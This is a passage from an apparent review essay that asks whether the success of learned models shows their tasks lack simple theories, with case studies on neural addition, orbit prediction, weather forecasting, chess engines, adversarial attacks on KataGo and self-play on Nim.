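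These findings have two limitations, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the units, so they could only find rules that people recognise. The models also read each number up to a certain size (1,000 for Llama3-8B) as a single symbol. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to schoolbook addition, which works on separate digits.

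*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a much tidier account, in which three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, like the thread of a screw, and add them by the Clock method. A number's position along the axis gives its rough size, and its angle gives its remainder. Decimal notation works similarly, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two every hundred. A model could instead add the positions along the axis, but preliminary tests on GPT-J suggest that this would be much less accurate because the positions are noisy.

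GPT-J appears in both studies, so the different verdicts can't simply be due to different models. The papers may conflict partly because they describe different steps. A unit that responds to even numbers could get the remainder it needs from the helix's angle, and a unit that responds to a range could get the number's rough size from the axis. Nikankin and colleagues similarly call an earlier account, based on waves, a partial view of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts still differ on how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. The trigonometric account uses one formula for every sum, whereas the bag of heuristics has thousands of units that each help with some sums. For Llama3-8B, the experiments that switched units off are good evidence for the bag.

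In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found something between the two when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model made by the company, adds two-digit numbers. One pathway approximates the sum and another looks up its last digit. A blogger's review of the paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, describes a component that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. For 36 + 59, 95 is the only number that fits both an estimate of "somewhere between 91 and 99" and a final 5.

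The table of last digits resembles a bag of heuristics in having a separate entry for each pair of digits, but there are only 55 pairs (counting 6 and 9 the same as 9 and 6), and together with a decent estimate they cover every two-digit sum. This is close to the method of McCracken and colleagues, in which each component gives a set of candidates and the answer is the number in all of them. So the difference between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is a matter of degree and depends mainly on how many rules there are and whether they cover every case. Llama3-8B still gets some sums wrong, so its rules don't cover every case.

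### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion has two simple theories. Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two focal points. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet and the Sun together:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's theory is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's also gives the force and applies to many problems besides orbits.

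Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, with masses and orbits that varied between solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. The training data contained 20 billion symbols.

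The network's predictions were extremely accurate on solar systems outside the training data, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The network could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

To find out what explained this accuracy, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. The probe adapts a trained network to a new task using a small amount of data, then examines how the network extends what it has learned to other cases. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should do this in ways that depend on masses, positions and velocities, because these determine everything that happens next in that theory.

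In the paper's simpler example, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. A transformer learns to predict its moves. The researchers then label each position 0 or 1 at random, adapt the network to a few examples of the labels, and repeat this many times with new labels. If the network keeps track of where the walker is, two walks that end in the same place should always get the same label. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. Yet its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

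For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 small datasets. In each, the quantity to predict was a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. They compared the network with a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different situations, and different predictions for planets in similar situations.

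They also adapted the network to predict the force itself. Even after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. On a set of 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula relating the network's predicted forces to the masses and the distance. Five different samples gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three left out distance altogether. For the model that received the masses and positions directly, the same program found Newton's law every time.

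Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law. They may be right, but the formulas are weaker evidence than they look. A search program has to return some formula even when the network's predictions are poor, so a strange formula need not correspond to anything inside the network. The experiment also measured how the network adapts to a new task, which is not quite the same as how it predicts orbits. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict orbits, so the network could lack Newton's law and still have a simple method.

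### Changing how the problem reaches the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports networks that use simple methods. It attributes the failure to how Vafa and colleagues posed the problem and makes three changes.

Liu and colleagues' first change was to give the network coordinates instead of bins. Each bin had been a separate symbol that started with random numbers attached to it, so at first the network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It had to learn the layout of space from the data. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the internal numbers of the network that Vafa and colleagues had published, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without an accurate map, the network can't work out distances or a force that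 depends on them. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

But coordinates cause another problem, because small errors build up as the network predicts one position from the last, and its planets soon crash into the sun or fly off to infinity. The second change was to add a little random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. After this, networks with coordinates predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of data tested. (Without the noise they could do worse on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.)

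The networks now had a clean method, but it was Kepler's. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from a network's internal numbers almost perfectly, and the force much less well. The third change was to reduce the number of past positions that the network could use from 100 to two. Newton's law needs no more than that:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

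Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). The acceleration points towards the star, so it is (−1, 0). The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position, and the true one is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network limited to two positions can't fit a whole ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, but it can do this. The R² values show which quantities Liu and colleagues could read from each network:

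| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The reply does not fully refute the original result. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits with one time step instead of two. They also looked for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapts to a new task. A quantity may be readable from a network that doesn't use it, and Vafa and colleagues designed their probe partly to avoid this problem. Running the inductive bias probe on the Newtonian network would be useful.

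Still, the reply makes it hard to attribute the original failure to planetary motion. Orbits obeyed the same law in both papers, and Liu and colleagues got a different solution by changing the form of the input, the noise and the length of the network's memory. According to the abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, such assumptions need not contain much knowledge of the law, but without them "it is impossible to learn".

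That slightly overstates the support for the third assumption, because Liu and colleagues limited the memory to two positions knowing that Newton's law needs exactly two. The networks' accuracy would not have led them to this choice, because networks with longer memories made better predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. An engineer who wanted the best predictions and didn't know Newton's law would therefore have kept the longer memory and would not have trained the network that contains the law.

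For both addition and orbits, training can produce either a clean solution or an apparent tangle, depending on choices unrelated to whether the task has a simple law. A tangled network is therefore weak evidence that its task has no simple theory. Tasks without a simple law would presumably produce tangles more often, but nobody knows how much more often. The clean solutions were also easier to recognise because the researchers already knew the mathematics. Liu and colleagues concede that their method requires knowing in advance what to look for, and for a task such as translation nobody knows what the equivalent of a force or an ellipse would be.

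## Weather forecasting

Meteorologists knew the basic physics of the atmosphere long before anyone trained a network to predict it, and had spent decades building forecasting systems on that physics. Learned models now beat those systems on most measures. Weather forecasting therefore tests the third premise of the inference from success, that a system built on a simple theory would have matched the learned models.

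### How a physical forecast works

The theory consists mainly of three conservation laws. Conservation of mass means that air flowing into a region must flow out or make the air there denser. Conservation of momentum means that the wind changes only when a force acts on it, such as the force from a difference in pressure. Conservation of energy means that air warms or cools only when it gains or loses heat, or when it contracts or expands. The equations fit on a page, with a few additions for water vapour and the Earth's rotation.

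Nobody can solve them exactly for the real atmosphere, so forecasters use numerical weather prediction. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, works out how each cell will change over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day it needs. For example, a west wind of 10 metres per second might blow across cells 9 km wide, with air 2°C colder in the next cell to the west. In 450 seconds the air moves 4.5 km, or half a cell, so the temperature falls by half the difference:

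change in temperature = −(wind speed × time step ÷ cell width) × temperature difference = −(10 × 450 ÷ 9,000) × 2 = −1°C

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), supported by 34 countries, runs the leading physical system. Its most detailed forecast, HRES, uses cells about 9 km wide and 137 vertical levels. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ten-day HRES forecast takes around an hour.

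The calculation also needs a starting value for every cell, although most cells contain no instrument. ECMWF combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast made earlier (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). This produces an analysis, a best estimate of the current weather everywhere. Small errors in the analysis can grow into large ones within days, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of them predict a storm in Paris, the chance of one is roughly 30%.

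The last ingredient is a much less tidy set of hand-made formulas, called parametrisations. A cloud can be far smaller than a grid cell, so the equations for the grid cannot represent it. Parametrisations instead estimate the effects of clouds, rain and turbulence from a cell's average temperature, humidity and wind. Meteorologists keep revising these formulas. Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026) reports that ECMWF has reworked how it models sudden downpours, which are hard to predict because they form over small areas.

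### Three learned models

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, contains none of the conservation laws. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, with 227 numbers at each of about a million points, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Each prediction is then used as the current weather for the next step, and 40 steps give a ten-day forecast.

The network's first layer moves the information from the grid to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Each of the next 16 layers updates the numbers at every mesh point using those at connected points, some nearby and some very far away. The last layer converts the result into a change to the current weather at each grid point. Lam and colleagues fitted GraphCast's 36.7 million weights to 39 years of weather by reducing the average squared error of its predictions.

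*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, describes a network that takes the two previous states of the weather and refines random noise in stages into a plausible state 12 hours ahead. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so repeating the process with new noise produces an ensemble of possible forecasts.

ECMWF has built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), with a design close to GraphCast's. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of South Asian monsoon forecasts, AIFS was trained first on weather from 1979 to 2018, then on the analyses that ECMWF uses for its daily forecasts.

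| Learned model | Physical rival | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, up to 10 days ahead | HRES | Better on 90.3% of 1,380 targets | Under a minute on one specialised chip |
| GenCast, up to 15 days ahead | ECMWF's ensemble | Significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets | About 8 minutes per forecast on one specialised chip |
| AIFS, up to 10 days ahead | ECMWF's physical system | Better for the vast majority of variables and lead times | Minutes, with about a thousandth of the energy |

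The assessment of AIFS comes from *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and the energy figure from *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for Alpine power companies. A target is one variable at one altitude and one lead time, such as the temperature 5 km up, three days ahead. GraphCast did worse than HRES mostly in the stratosphere, which was given the least weight in its training. With the two highest levels excluded, it did significantly better than HRES on 99.7% of targets. Neither count includes rain, because the rainfall records are unreliable.

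Weather forecasting differs from Sutton's usual story, in which the hand-built method cannot make use of faster computers. Physical forecasts had improved for decades as computing power grew but, as Lam and colleagues point out, there was no practical way to improve them directly from archives of past weather.

In late 2026, forecasting centres run both learned and physical models. ECMWF has run its learned model, AIFS, around the clock since February 2025 and an ensemble version since July 2025, and in 2026 it upgraded both AIFS and its physical system. NOAA, the American weather agency, runs three learned systems, one of which combines learned and physical ensembles. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the main one uses 0.3% of the computing power of its physical counterpart, and that NOAA does not intend it as a replacement.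 Replacement would be difficult partly because, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, the learned models in daily use still get their starting conditions from the conventional process, which includes a physical forecast.

### Physics in the training data

The learned models depend on physics for their training too. GraphCast and GenCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. ECMWF produced it by running a 2016 version of its physical model through past decades, repeatedly correcting it with observations from each period. Where there were no observations, as over much of the ocean, the model's equations filled the gaps. So the networks did not have to infer the state of the atmosphere from scattered thermometer and satellite readings.

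A network can outdo the physical model that produced its training data, ERA5, because the data include corrections from observations every 12 hours, whereas a physical forecast for next week receives none. If the physical model tends to make valleys too cold at night, the observations will partly correct this in ERA5, and a network can learn the corrected pattern. Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the NOAA centre that built the agency's learned models, told reporters that "much of the gain in skill" came from training on analysis data.

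Lam and colleagues therefore decline to call GraphCast a replacement for traditional methods. Its better scores show that physics and data together outperform physics alone, so they are weaker evidence against the value of theory than they appear.

ECMWF is now testing how much of this help a network needs. In November 2026 it announced that it was starting real-time runs of AI-DOP, a model that forecasts directly from observations without any analysis. If such models eventually match AIFS, it will be much harder to attribute the networks' success to the equations.

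### Weather outside the training data

A physical law should hold in conditions that nobody has seen, but a network fitted to past weather might fail there. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on records for heat, cold and wind. A record was any value more extreme than all those in the data from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately.

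GraphCast and most of the other networks beat HRES across all weather, but HRES beat every network on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The networks predicted too few records and forecast them as too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

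*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) objects that the comparison was unfair. Training on squared error pushes a network to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES predicts one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 41°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. The network predicts 40°C, so it never forecasts a record in this situation, even if it has correctly learned both possibilities. A single run of a physical model forecasts a record half the time.

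This explains why the networks predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On the days that reach 42°C, the network's forecast is always 2° too low. If the physical run is no better informed, it is exactly right half the time and 4° too low the other half, which gives a mean squared error of 8, against 4 for the network. HRES had smaller errors than the networks on records, so it must have had better information about those days or a general tendency towards extremes. (It did forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times.)

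Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, and here the learned models do better. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on heat in 2022: WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and Google's newer WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, they scored 21% and 24% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on a standard measure of predicting whether a record would be broken. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles, which were slightly larger.

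These results used ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth. Against ERA5 the ranking was mixed, with the physical ensemble predicting records better at some lead times. The two datasets often differ on which records occurred. ERA5 has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analyses have 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%, when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. That is good evidence for heat, though it covers one year, and Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind. They also accept that networks may have trouble going beyond their training data.

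Predicting a local record is also a fairly mild test. A temperature that London has never reached may be common in Madrid, and a network can apply what it learned in one place to another. This may be why GraphCast did well at predicting Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that rainfall as a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

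Learned models have more difficulty predicting storms stronger than any in their training data. Researchers can test this by removing strong storms from the data and retraining the network. Zhang and colleagues summarise such a test of a network called FourCastNet, which predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included comparable storms. They add that learned models tend to underestimate the most intense storms, so physical models have the advantage for these storms. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the Chinese network Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone paths better than physical models overall, but worse when a storm makes a rare sudden turn.

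Newer learned models do better on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 cyclones and reports that two operational networks outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network trained further on a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. Most of these storms presumably resembled earlier ones, so the results don't show how well the networks would forecast an unprecedented one.

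These scores don't measure whether a network has learned any physics, a question that also arose for the networks that predicted orbits. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) tests this more directly with four experiments on Pangu-Weather. Each adds an artificial local disturbance, such as a change to the starting conditions, and tracks how its effects spread. The laws of motion limit how such effects can travel, so a network that had only memorised typical sequences of weather maps would probably get them wrong. A physical model has an advantage here because it calculates the spread from the equations. Real storms provide some evidence that networks learn physical relationships. The operational networks in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reproduce the way wind depends on pressure in ECMWF's analyses, once other differences are removed.

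### What the learned models defeated

Someone who infers from the success of learned models that their tasks lack simple theories can reply that weather is no counterexample. A forecasting system consists of a page of equations and a great many parametrisations, and only the equations are a simple theory. The parametrisations cover many interacting processes and are closer to what Marr called a Type 2 theory. On this view, the networks outperformed the parametrisations rather than the equations.

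Several facts support the reply. Lam and colleagues note that earlier learned models helped most where accurate equations were less available, such as in predicting rain over the next few hours from radar images. The hybrid model NeuralGCM keeps the equations for large-scale motion and replaces the parametrisations with a network. Price and colleagues describe it as competitive with physical ensembles, though on a much coarser grid.

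The best evidence comes from a simple correction that Wessel and colleagues applied to the physical ensemble. For each place and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit six numbers that adjust the ensemble's average temperature and its spread. Three days ahead, the correction improved the ensemble's overall score for surface temperature by 14%. The scores of WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 were 17% and 25% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. So a large part of the networks' lead came from local errors regular enough for a short formula to remove.

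The reply is less convincing higher in the atmosphere. GraphCast's errors were 7% to 14% smaller than those of HRES for the pattern of pressure about 5 km above the ground, where large-scale motion matters most and the equations should be most accurate. But errors from badly represented clouds can spread upwards, so the reply could still be right.

If the defender is right, the operational task has no simple theory at the accuracy GenCast reaches. But the defender also concedes that a task can have a short, correct theory for much of what happens while learned models still beat every system built on it. So the premise that such a system would keep up with learned models is not generally true. If nobody had discovered the conservation laws, a network trained directly on observations might have beaten forecasters' rules of thumb by a huge margin. Anyone who inferred from that success that the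 motion of the atmosphere has no simple theory would have been wrong.

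## Chess, Go and Nim

The rules of chess fit on a page and, unlike the equations for the weather, leave nothing out. They determine the best move in every position, so in one sense chess already has a simple and complete theory. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that such games have a fixed outcome under perfect play, which is either a win for one particular side or a draw. To find out which, one can work backwards from finished games:

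- A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
- Every other position is a draw.

No computer can do this for chess or Go, because there are too many positions. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 (about 10^172) arrangements.

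In a footnote, Marr accepted that exhaustive search could solve chess in principle, but he was more interested in the pieces of computation that people apply to the game. He wanted a fairly general theory, shown to work for some class of chess games, along with evidence that people play games in that class. The theory would not have to cover every possible position. For chess and Go, then, a simple theory worth having is a short description of how to pick good moves without trying nearly everything.

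### Deep Blue's chess knowledge

Sutton's first example is from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He attributes the win to "massive, deep search", and says that it dismayed the researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. Deep Blue did search 100 to 200 million positions per second, but it also contained a great deal of human knowledge.

A chess program cannot search to the end of most games, so it looks some moves ahead and scores each position it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function. A crude one adds up the pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. If the search stops there, White has gained 1 point and the capture looks good. One move later Black takes the queen, and White is 8 points down. Deeper search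 can therefore make up for a crude evaluation function, and a program with a better one can search less deeply. With a perfect evaluation function, it would need to look only one move ahead.

Deep Blue's designers worked on both its search and its chess knowledge. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list "a complex evaluation function" among the reasons for its success, along with special search chips, parallel hardware and a database of grandmaster games. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on the program's chess knowledge from August 1996. Campbell recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team doubled the system's size and speed and also "added a lot more knowledge about chess".

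The team changed all of this between the two matches, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Sutton is right that the search was essential. But people wrote both the search and the evaluation, so Deep Blue was a hand-built model. Its victory showed that such a model could beat the best human player if it searched enough positions, and is no evidence for the inference from success.

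### Learned evaluation

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned the evaluation instead. It began with the rules of chess and random weights, and improved by playing against itself. Its network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to decide which moves to examine further. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search ranked highest, and the value to match the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

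Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, set out the rule that the search follows. At each position it examines the move with the highest priority:

priority = average value found so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. The second term is 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3 for an untried move with a policy probability of 20%, and 0.015 for one with a probability of 0.1%. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the search will try the first move very soon but may ignore the second for a long time. This saves a lot of computation when the policy is good.

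AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs of the time, but Stockfish's developers kept their own search instead of copying AlphaZero's design. In August 2020, they added a small network to evaluate positions. The network has to be small because the search uses it millions of times per second. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program saves computation by adjusting the sums in the first layer instead of recalculating them.

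The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* puts the network's early gain at around 100 Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win. At first the program still used the hand-written evaluation when one side was well ahead in material, but version 16.1 removed it. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 27 points for that version, but it also had an improved main network and a second, smaller one, so the removal may account for little of the gain. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44.

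Stockfish remains a mixture of hand-built and learned parts. People designed its search, and they continue to choose what information its network receives. Version 18, for instance, added inputs that describe threats. Some of the training data still comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source learned program modelled on AlphaZero.

The hand-written evaluation that the network replaced was a long list of features with carefully tuned numbers, which is closer to a rulebook than to a simple theory. It was also already part of a program that no human could beat. If the standard is playing better than any person, a hand-built model met it, and the network's improvement bears only on the last 100 rating points or so. A simple piece count combined with a deep search can be described briefly, and it plays respectable chess on a fast computer. But nobody could use it at the board, and it explains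 little about why a move is good, so it is hardly the theory that Marr had in mind.

### Concepts and look-ahead in chess networks

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so anything in its network that resembles human chess theory must come from chess itself or from the way the program learned it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) tested whether simple formulas could predict human concepts, such as king safety, from the network's internal numbers. Once the network was trained, the formulas predicted many of these concepts accurately. Much of this information appeared during one period of training, around the time the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

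This is good evidence that players have found real regularities in chess. It does not show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves, and the same doubt applied to the forces in the networks that predicted orbits. A list of concepts is also not a theory of the game, because a player still has to know what to do when king safety and material favor different moves.

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that people did not already have. After showing that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack, they extracted candidate concepts from the network's internal activations. They used versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training to select complex positions that illustrate each concept. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions together with AlphaZero's choices, and got better at solving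 positions of the same kind. With only four players, and with practice possibly explaining some of the improvement, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that human chess theory was incomplete in ways that people could repair. That weakens any argument that assumes experts had already found everything there was to find.

A network could also choose good moves by calculating ahead rather than by judging the current position. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela's network without its search program. They used puzzles with one best line of play that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Replacing the network's internal activity at a square with activity from a different position had an unusually large effect on its choice of move when a future move would land on that square. The network therefore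 seems to represent later moves and use them to choose the first one.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that in these puzzles learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead.

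So the network contains concepts that players would recognise, some calculation and some habits, in a mix that varies with the position. Jenner and colleagues concede they don't know exactly what algorithms it uses. Even a full account might not be a theory of chess, because a network that calculates ahead is partly doing what exhaustive search does, on a much smaller scale.

### A simple rule that Go programs missed

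In Go, players take turns placing stones on the board, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. When two groups surround each other, people can often tell which will survive by counting the empty points next to each. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any human. Yet it badly misjudges some large groups that form a closed loop.

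Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this weakness by training a second program only to beat KataGo. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing Go well. In the games it won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

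KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and two further repairs. For the first repair, they alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. The table shows how often attackers won. The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

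| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after extra training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, after more of it | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more still | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

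The researchers trained new attackers along the way, so the figures don't measure steady progress or decline. Each repair worked against the attacks it was designed for. The December 2023 version, for instance, no longer lost to the original attacker. But small changes to the size or surroundings of the loop defeated it again, although people find the variants about equally easy to handle.

The other repair used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The new program lost to the same kind of attack. This ruled out the type of network as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program trained only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games, without encountering the positions where that method fails.

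Counting the empty points next to two groups is a simple and correct rule, though it covers only a small part of Go and is not a theory of the game. Amateurs easily learn to judge the positions it applies to, but a program that beats every professional failed to learn this even from many relevant examples. So a learned program that wins may still miss simple regularities in its task.

### Nim

Nim has a complete theory that fits in a few lines. Two players take turns removing objects from piles. On each turn a player removes as many as they like from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton published the solution in 1901. It starts by writing the size of each pile in binary, that is, as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

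| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the exclusive-or of the piles, also called the nim-sum. It has a 1 wherever a column contains an odd number of 1s. If the whole row is 0, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player has a winning move, which is to make the whole row 0. Here only the twos column has an odd number of 1s. The only move that makes every column even is to cut the pile of 3 to 1, leaving 1, 4 and 5.

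The proof is almost as short. Any move changes exactly one pile, so it changes at least one digit and turns an all-even position into an uneven one. From an uneven position, a player can make every column even by picking a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in every odd column. The leftmost change turns a 1 into a 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty table is all even, so a player who keeps leaving even columns takes the last object.

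Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With five piles, the network's value output classified positions as winning or losing with 90% accuracy. Accuracy was just over 60% with six piles and stayed near 50%, no better than chance, with seven. Yet seven-pile Nim has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess.

The network made striking errors even with five piles. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the two 5s cancel out and the 1 and 3 combine to 2, so the winning move is to cut the 9 to 2. The network gave a 97.4% probability to cutting it to 1. The rule for choosing moves then kept the search away from the winning move. The shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search visited that move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than 4 million.

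They attribute the difficulty to parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. In chess, half the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, and training can start from such partial clues. In Nim, if a single pile is hidden, the rest can give no indication of who is winning. A network that has learned part of the rule may therefore predict no better than one that has learned nothing, in which case training has no signal for how to improve it.

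Two control experiments partly support this explanation. Zhou and Riis first replaced the network with tables that had a separate entry for each position. On five piles, the table for choosing moves became about twice as accurate as the network, but the table for predicting the winner was no better. They then changed the rules so that each player owns some of the piles and may take objects only from those. The network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But that strategy is to take one object at a time, which almost any learner would pick up quickly, so this control doesn't isolate parity very well.

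Zhou and Riis tested one fairly small type of network, and they do not claim that self-play can never master Nim. Other designs or settings might do better. Riis later proved, in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), that a restricted class of networks cannot play perfectly from a single position on boards of every size. The networks in this class have a number of layers and a range of weights that stay fixed as the board grows. Ordinary networks do not meet all the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't fully explain the earlier failures.

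Riis also got around the problem by showing the network the previous position as well. Suppose a player leaves 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 2. Since the nim-sum was 0 before, it now equals the exclusive-or of 5 and 2, which is 7. The network can get this number from the one pile that changed, without combining all the piles. The reply is to cut the 4 to 3, which leaves 1, 3 and 2. In an experiment with 20 piles and a million examples of correct replies, a network given both positions learned to return the nim-sum to 0, whereas one given only the current position did badly. As with the orbits, success depended on the form of the input. Riis leaves open whether a network could discover the method through self-play, without examples of correct replies.

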